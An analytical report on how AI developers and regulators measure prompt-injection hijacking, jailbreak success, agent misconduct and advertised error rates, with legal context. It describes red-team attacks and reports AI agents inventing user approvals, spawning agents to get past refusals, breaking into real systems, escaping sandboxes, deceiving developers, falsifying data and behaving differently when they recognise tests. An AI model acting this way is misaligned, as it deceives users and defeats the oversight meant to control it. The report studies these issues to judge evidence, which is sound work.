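xAI reports that attackers hijacked Grok 4 in 2% of AgentDojo tests. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed, simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, messages and banking, and hides a malicious task in the data it reads. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI reports 0.00 with reasoning and 0.03 without. It credits Grok 4's resistance to safety instructions in the system prompt.

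A low rate on a standard test may show only that a model resists familiar attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests in which US government staff ran AgentDojo on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for that model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that weren't used during development. xAI doesn't mention tailoring any attacks to Grok, so a determined attacker might do far better than 2%.

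CAISI also tried each attack 25 times, using attacks with five different malicious aims. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance of success each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. The average also gives equal weight to aims of very different severity, such as sending a stranger a harmless email and stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

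xAI's AgentHarm results are 14% for Grok 4 and 8% to 10% for Grok 4 Fast. They measure something else: how often the model went along with malicious agent tasks when the user asked openly. AgentHarm can also test jailbreaks, but xAI published only the results without them. In ordinary chat, Grok 4 answered less than 0.5% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and about 1% at most with one. Plain requests for malicious agent tasks therefore succeeded much more often than jailbreaks in chat. A reader who compared the two rates without looking at the goals might conclude that jailbreaks make Grok safer.

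### DeepSeek and the American models

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The ratio alone doesn't show how vulnerable either group was, since the rates could be 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%.

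NIST reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's 94% falls outside TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, so the two sources probably describe different tests or ways of grading.

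TechRepublic also states that CAISI ran the models from local copies. This can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release them for download. CAISI must have used an online service for those three, and the service may have filtered some requests or replies. Even if filters had stopped four out of five harmful replies, the American models would have answered only 40% of the requests with no filters, so filters alone are unlikely to explain the gap. However, a well-known technique favors developers who have trained their models to resist it, and a new one might have produced a smaller gap.

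The government had an interest in the outcome too. NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates". But CAISI stressed that the results were preliminary and did not endorse any developer, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in more detail, and its results are less one-sided. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and it refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests. But in another test, it never refused to develop working exploits for software flaws. American models that aren't available for download also held out longer than GLM-5.2 against a program that kept improving its hijacking attacks.

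For the hijacking test, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most successful public attack against each model and another set to measure that attack's success rate. Using the same scenarios for both would exaggerate the rate. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and a tester tries each on 30 scenarios. The best one will probably succeed on at least four, or 13%, by luck alone.

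CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without additional filters, as a company that downloaded them might. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the products, but it doesn't isolate the models' own resistance. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail the replies contained, because a reply can comply with a request without being useful. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, which a judge that scored only compliance would have missed.

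### Outside testers and Anthropic on the same models

Anthropic also paid for a week-long contest, hosted by Gray Swan, in which outside experts competed for prizes by attacking models whose names were hidden. Anthropic published the results in June 2026 in the card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's July card gives the automated attacker's results for two of the same models. In both tests, the models ran with reasoning on and product safeguards off.

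| Model and setting | Outside experts | Anthropic's automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 0.41% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 0.07% | 7.14% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.1% | 0.31% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 0.07% | 2.25% |

The success rates in Anthropic's own tests are 3 to 100 times higher than those in the human experts' tests, although a developer's own tests might be expected to produce lower rates. The automated attacker had practiced on the same scenarios Anthropic used for the final test. The human experts faced new scenarios and didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't easily exploit a particular model's known weaknesses.

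The counting rules widened the gap. Each expert could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, but any number of failed ones. Suppose an expert fails 19 times and then finds an attack that works every time. The expert's recorded success rate would be one in 20, or 5%. A program that found the same attack, also on its 20th attempt, and kept using it would finish with 181 successes in 200 attempts, or about 90%.

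The two tests also give different comparisons of the models on computer use. The experts had the same success rate against both models, 0.07%, but the automated attacker succeeded three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. The experts' contest had only three computer-use scenarios, and at that rate it must have produced very few successes. The automated test is therefore better evidence of a difference between the models, at least for an attacker who can practice.

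Comparisons within the contest are more reliable, because the experts attacked all the models under the same rules. Across all settings, the share of attacks that succeeded was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for the older Sonnet 4.6, and 3.08% for GPT-5.5. The other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, so GPT-5.5 might have done worse without them.

### What attack rates are good for

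A developer that keeps the scenarios, attacker, number of attempts and judge the same can use attack rates to track progress. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 two months later. Anthropic trained the attacker on earlier models, so its attacks may have suited those models better, which could explain some of the drop. But attackers also broke fewer scenarios in all three settings, which would be unlikely if Opus 5 were no more resistant. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to prompt injection had improved again by September.

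A fixed set of attacks eventually stops being informative, as OpenAI's Standard evaluations did. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark of prompt-injection attacks in the summer of 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

Red-team tests also find weaknesses that ordinary traffic rarely reveals, as the tests that extracted whole books did. Suppose one agent session in 100,000 encounters a malicious web page, and 2% of those attacks succeed. A sample of one million sessions would contain about ten attacks, and the chance that all of them failed would be 82%. A company that examined the sample could truthfully report zero hijackings, even though an attacker who targeted its users could succeed within a few dozen attempts.

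A single successful attack can be valuable even without a rate, because it shows that a weakness exists and gives the developer something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. That doesn't mean every model was easy to hijack, because the models faced an average of about 19,000 attempts each, and even a 0.02% success rate would have produced about four successes.

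Success rates in that contest differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more secure. CAISI also reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. A benchmark made from attacks on less resistant models can therefore make a more resistant model look safer than it is.

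## Misconduct by AI agents: Anthropic's monitoring figures and METR's review

AI agents sometimes break rules even when nobody is attacking them. An agent that can't finish a task may work around a permission check or claim that the user approved something. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, Anthropic reported seeing such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, such as a command to run or a message to the user, and an agent produces one at each step of its work.

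Anthropic counted cases in which Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to carry out some version of a user's request. In one case, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In another, an agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from a person, so the model started a new agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review. A separate safeguard blocked that command, so the figure includes failed attempts. Launching other agents with their permission checks switched off was rarer, at less than 0.001% of completions.

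The completions came from inside Anthropic and included both ordinary work and test transcripts, so the figure isn't a rate for customers. An automated system examined them after the fact. Anthropic doesn't say next to the figure how many completions it monitored or what share of internal use they made up. It refers readers to an appendix of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for details of the system. According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that report also disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

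### What a monitor misses

A monitor catches only some of the misconduct that occurs. If people have confirmed its detections, the true rate is

true rate = confirmed detections / (completions monitored × recall)

Suppose a company monitors 10 million completions and confirms 500 cases of misconduct, a detected rate of 0.005%. The table shows the true rate for different values of recall.

| Recall | True number of cases | True rate |
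|---|---|---|
| 80% | 625 | 0.006% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.5% |

The true rate can't be lower than the rate of confirmed detections, but it can be much higher. Anthropic's figure may not be a firm minimum, because the company attributes it to an automated pipeline and doesn't say that people confirmed every case.

A company can measure a monitor's recall, the share of misconduct it catches, by planting examples in the records and checking how many the monitor flags. The result applies only to the kinds of misconduct the company planted. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of open rule-breaking but 1% of subtle sabotage, and it finds 400 cases of rule-breaking and five of sabotage. The true number is about 500 of each, or 1,000 in total. If the company had planted only open rule-breaking, it would apply the 80% to all 405 detections and estimate 506 cases,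 about half the true total. Recall for kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of is unknown, because a company can't plant examples of them.

Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, long-term deception or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). This result doesn't put an upper limit on how often these behaviors happen without the monitor's recall for each behavior, meaning the share of actual cases it catches.

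Anthropic's search for past break-ins shows how a check can miss serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skills. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and that Anthropic noticed in August while gathering records for METR.

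Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a method that finds four out of four known cases could still have a recall as low as 47% (the 95% lower limit). Recall could be even lower for other kinds of break-in, because the four cases were alike: one outside partner had built all the tests involved.

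The wider search also lowered the rate by a factor of about 2,500, from 0.002% (three incidents in 141,000 transcripts) to 0.0000008% (four in 481 million). The larger set includes many records of work unrelated to hacking.

In the September card, Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers, not its own evaluations, caught the recent incidents it discusses. One partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed test environment, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, which it discovered only because it now knew what to look for. Anthropic considers the incident mild because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

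### Completions or tasks

A long task can take an agent thousands of completions. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of misconduct, 1% of tasks with 100 completions would contain at least one case. The share would be 9.5% for tasks with 1,000 completions and 39% for tasks with 5,000.

These percentages are probably too high, because an agent that has invented one approval is likely to keep relying on it. If bad completions occur in groups of ten within a task, only about 1% of the 1,000-completion tasks would be affected. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the share of tasks with at least one confirmed case, grouped by task length. Judging whole tasks could also catch more misconduct, since an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

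OpenAI has published figures that are closer to a rate per task. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn. A monitor then rated the results by severity. Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063%) and Sol 73 (0.135%). Serious flags mark actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Milder flags, which include overstating confidence or success, were far more common, at 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Astra's rate of misconduct is therefore 0.06% if only serious flags count, or about 14% if milder ones do too. Both rates cover only the last turn of each task, so they leave out any earlier misconduct.

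The number of serious flags fell by 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. The interval also assumes that the monitor was equally good at catching both models' misconduct. OpenAI says it identified misconduct by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. It also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misconduct but only 37% of Astra's, the true numbers would be 91 for Sol and 92 for Astra, which is no improvement.

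### METR's review of the claim that risk is low

In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic based its judgment on monitoring results, tests of its models and limits on what the models can do. It had previously rated the risk "very low", but changed the rating because the break-ins had made the company less certain.

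METR, which also tests Anthropic's models for system cards, published a review of that argument on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its reasoning without checking it against the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

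METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if their behavior stays the same.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model passes an assessment 95% of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3% if a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, but only to about 14% if it would pass 60% of the time.

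The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitor too much, and could not have discovered this without METR's review.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply. METR has since had more access to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

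### Astra's 0% and 12%

Developers can also create an opportunity for misconduct and count how often a model takes it. OpenAI did this with ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. It chose some of the hardest challenges and planted a second flag in a honeypot, a service outside the assignment that a model could attack if it couldn't solve the real problem. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and so had reason to cheat.

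The comparison could mislead if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar honeypots. OpenAI built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models seriously overstepped while working on such challenges. On September 9, OpenAI added to the card that it hadn't created honeypot training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident. Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI presents the result as evidence that the effects of this training carried over to the test.

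Outsiders can't easily check whether companies' training simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, a problem Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Tests that a company builds after training are less open to this objection. OpenAI built one such test to see how a model reacts when an automatic reviewer rejects its command. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

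OpenAI doesn't state the number of honeypot runs in the card's text, but it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. Even if that was a single case, there were at least about 400 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate of attacks on the honeypot would then be at most about 0.75%, and the limit would be lower with more runs.

That limit applies only to more runs of the same test, which used two planted services. Those two services are also the whole sample for estimating what share of all such services Astra would attack. It attacked neither, which is compatible with a share of up to 78%. OpenAI cautions that the zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

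Astra did break rules in other tests. When it ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error, it looked for a workaround in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In simulated office work, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. With the instructions that users get by default, which cover asking for confirmation, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, so Sol's rate fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

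The UK's AI Security Institute got a much worse result in a situation close to the honeypot test. It placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12% (interval 9% to 15%), Astra took malicious actions outside the assignment. It wrote harmful code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust.

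When the institute ruled out the internet more explicitly in the instructions, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4% (interval 0.05% to 1.4%). The same model's rate of going beyond its assignment in a hacking challenge is therefore 0%, 0.4% or 12%. The 12% is the most relevant to users who don't spell out every limit. Readers can't tell from it whether Astra is better than Sol, because OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings gives no rate for Sol.

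The institute based the simulation on attacks that models had carried out on real projects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. The 21% rate is more than 2,000 times the 0.01% in Anthropic's monitoring, but the two measurements differ in almost every way, including the model, the unit and the difficulty of the tasks.

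### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If it recognizes a share a of the tests,

measured rate = a × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

If the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, its rate of misbehavior in unrecognized situations is the measured rate divided by the share of tests it doesn't recognize. The correction is small if the model recognizes 10% of tests, but if it recognizes 90%, the rate is ten times the measured one.

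Models often mention in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). Correcting for a recognition rate of 50.6% would raise Astra's rate only to 0.34%, still far below Sol's. But if Astra had recognized 99% of the runs in which it would otherwise have cheated, its corrected rate would be 17%. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because it had only three days for its tests.

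In the Codex simulation, Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Suspicion doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced it. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

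But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1 and found signs of awareness that the model hadn't put into words. Removing the transcripts in which a model says it suspects a test therefore leaves an unknown number of recognized tests in the sample. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that such awareness might have weakened the alignment tests.

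A measured rate can also be too high because the model recognizes that it is in a test. In the UK institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 12% would overstate the danger in real use. The institute doesn't yet know how much these suspicions influenced Astra and is running further experiments. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had described real parts of their surroundings as simulated. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake can therefore still be dangerous.

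In follow-up work on the 43 runs, Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about how far this improvement reflects models learning to stay within their limits rather than getting better at detecting tests.

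## Advertised error rates before regulators: Pieces Technologies and Workado

Outsiders rarely see the records behind a company's error rate. The news publishers got OpenAI's logs through a lawsuit, and consumer-protection authorities can demand the evidence behind a rate that a company uses to sell a product. Texas and federal investigations have tested the accuracy claims of two AI companies, Pieces Technologies and Workado. Neither develops a leading chatbot, but both made claims that depended on what they counted and which texts they tested.

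### One severe error in 100,000 summaries

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses, announced that it had passed 1 million summaries. It reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). Later that year it advertised a rate of under 0.001%, or one in 100,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*.

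The claimed limit had fallen by a factor of 100 within months. The software may have improved, since the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in August that the error rate was falling rapidly. Someone could also have misread a proportion as a percentage. At the top of the August announcement, Pieces gave the rate as "<.001", which is 0.1% as a proportion but one in 100,000 if read as a percentage. This second explanation is only a guess, and a count of errors and reviewed summaries would show whether it is right.

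Pieces published no such count in the August announcement and didn't define "severe". It said that it kept errors low with human supervision and AI programs that check each other's work, and that it guaranteed the rate by contract through its own program, SafeRead. In *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, the company called the lower rate "observed" and said that SafeRead audited the guaranteed rates, which means the company was auditing itself.

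The missing definition matters because "hallucination" usually means something the software invents. If a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, the omission might not count as one, though it could do as much harm as an invented diagnosis. Pieces also compared its rate with studies in which up to 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. A full record can hold years of notes, so it has far more chances to contain an error than a single summary does.

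Counting patients instead of summaries would also change the rate. One million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 each. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% per summary would give 1.4% of patients at least one summary with a severe error. At a rate of one per 100,000 summaries, the share would be 0.014%, or about one patient in 7,200.

### How many summaries Pieces would have had to review

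A reviewer who finds no severe errors must have read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 100,000 (by the rule of three, 3 / 0.00001). If the reviewer finds one severe error, the number rises to about 474,000. The table shows the sample sizes for the rate Pieces claimed in August 2023, the rate it claimed later, and the rate Amarasingham said the company was on track to reach. The last column is calculated at five minutes per summary.

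| Claimed rate | Reviews needed if no error turns up | Reviews needed if one does | Reading time with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 250 hours |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 25,000 hours |
| Under 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 250,000 hours |

One person could check the first claim in a couple of months. Checking the second would take 12 people about a year of full-time reading. Even a flawless review of every summary Pieces had written couldn't have established the third rate for the software, because there were only about a million summaries when Amarasingham mentioned it.

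A company could save time by having a program read every summary and asking people to check only the ones it flags. But if the program catches half of the severe errors, it has to screen 600,000 summaries to support the same claim, and someone first has to measure the share it catches. Counting doctors' corrections also misses errors. A hospital executive quoted in the August announcement cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries, but that percentage leaves out errors they didn't notice, such as an invented diagnosis.

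The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but the software may repeat a mistake in each new summary for the same patient. At 14 summaries per patient, 300,000 summaries cover only about 21,600 people.

### The Texas settlement

On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to the company in real time. Paxton's office said its investigation found that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

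Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists two of the disputed claims: a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. These limits are equal, though one would expect "critical" errors to be rarer if they were worse than "severe" ones.

Neither side published a true rate. "Likely inaccurate" could mean that investigators had found more severe errors than Pieces claimed, or that the company had reviewed too few summaries to know. A hospital would want to know which, because the first would make the software more dangerous than advertised, while the second would leave the danger unknown. By the time of the settlement, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of just under one in 100,000, up to 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination,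 compared with up to 5,400 at the rate Pieces had advertised in August 2023.

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, so no court ruled on the allegations. It carries no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises a metric for its software's output, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell customers how to use the products and how the products could cause harm. With these disclosures, a hospital could notice that a company has claimed an error rate of one in 100,000 after reviewing 3,000 summaries, though disclosure doesn't make the rate correct.

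Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only the rate and would end after five years, or after as little as one year if the state agreed. Pieces also accused Paxton's office of issuing a press release that misrepresented the agreement.

### Workado: 98% in advertisements, 53% in a test

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it just 53% accurate on general-purpose text, an error rate of 47% rather than the advertised 2%.

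The FTC attributed the problem to the model's training data. Workado said it had used blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, but according to the complaint, the data consisted of abstracts of scholarly articles. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) adds that the AI-written part came from ChatGPT. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado nevertheless claimed more than 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4.

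A detector of this kind learns which features separate the human examples from the AI examples in its training data. In abstracts, those features might be a certain sentence length or frequent use of particular connecting words. An AI-written advertisement for running shoes may have none of them, while a formal letter written by a person may have several. The detector could therefore classify new abstracts very accurately but do little better than guessing on other kinds of text.

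Suppose Workado's detector was right about 98% of academic texts and 53% of all others. A customer whose texts were 10% academic would see 57.5% accuracy. Accuracy would reach 90% only if about 82% of the texts were academic. Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain-language text, and the company had never tested whether the detector was equally accurate on it, according to the complaint as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025).

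CyberScoop reports that Workado took the model from Hugging Face and didn't build or train it. A company that adopts someone else's model can easily adopt its accuracy figure too, measured on whatever kind of text the original developers used. Workado also advertised a paid version that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

The FTC describes the 53% as an accuracy rate on general-purpose content, which suggests a mixture of human and AI texts. Truth in Advertising gives the figure as 53.2% and describes it as the share of AI-generated text that the model identified correctly, which would make it the detector's recall. If half the test texts were AI-written, an overall accuracy of 53.2% is barely better than chance. If 53.2% is the recall, the detector could still be useful, depending on how often it wrongly flagged human texts. Under both readings, the advertised 98% was wrong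 for general text.

The FTC received two public comments on its proposed order against Workado and approved the final version on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim, which puts the burden of proof on the company rather than on those who doubt its figures. It must also notify its customers.

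### What the law demands of frontier developers

Both cases rested on general consumer-protection law. The FTC used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices and would also apply if OpenAI or Anthropic advertised a false hallucination rate. But nobody has to check such a rate before the company publishes it. The newer laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, require more disclosure about severe risks but very little about everyday errors.

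| Rule | Ordinary error rates | Severe risks | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes, if advertised deceptively | Yes, if advertised deceptively | Only if the FTC investigates |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | No, unless they bear on a severe risk | Yes | Outside evaluators must test the model, with two exemptions |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how it manages them. The ban covers Anthropic's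 judgment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, but not GPT-5's rate of replies with a major factual error. A figure such as the rate of misconduct by Anthropic's agents could matter under SB 53 if the company used it to support that judgment.

The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that publishes a badly measured rate could therefore escape a penalty if it had reasonable grounds to believe the number. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

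Large frontier developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part, though they may report that none did. A system card can serve as the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An earlier draft of the law would have required audits from 2030, to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow, but the final version doesn't require them. Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, so outside researchers can't check the figures in them.

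SB 53 also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The strength of that rule depends on how specific the frameworks are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many companies promised to act "as appropriate" or said they "may consider" a step. If a company has promised only to consider a step, its claim of compliance is hard to prove false. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

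Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk, and it mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The copyright chapter includes safeguards against infringing output but doesn't require companies to publish a copying rate.

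The safety chapter goes further than SB 53 because it requires independent external evaluators to test the model. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so a developer that runs those benchmarks itself could use its own unchecked scores to help it avoid an outside evaluation. An evaluator who runs new tests may not find out whether the developer calculated its own results correctly.

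Newer rules mostly follow the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also targets catastrophic harm from frontier models. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The paper argues that governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden aims, but that tests of a model's output can't provide this evidence because the model could hide its aims during the test.

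Seth and Sankarapu consider output tests often adequate for narrower claims with more moderate consequences. A hallucination rate on a stated set of questions seems to be such a claim, because an outsider with the questions, replies and grading rules could recount the errors. Yet SB 53 and the EU's safety chapter leave that kind of figure largely to the developer.

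## What an independent check of a reported rate requires

Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and nothing sets a date for finishing the audits, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors are supposed to assess safety controls, so a company could keep its pledge without anyone checking a published error rate. A check of a rate has seven requirements:

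1. The auditor and the developer write down what counts as a bad output before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone can pick the definition that gives the best number. In OpenAI's search for passages from novels, a 50-word minimum would have cut the count from 14 to two.
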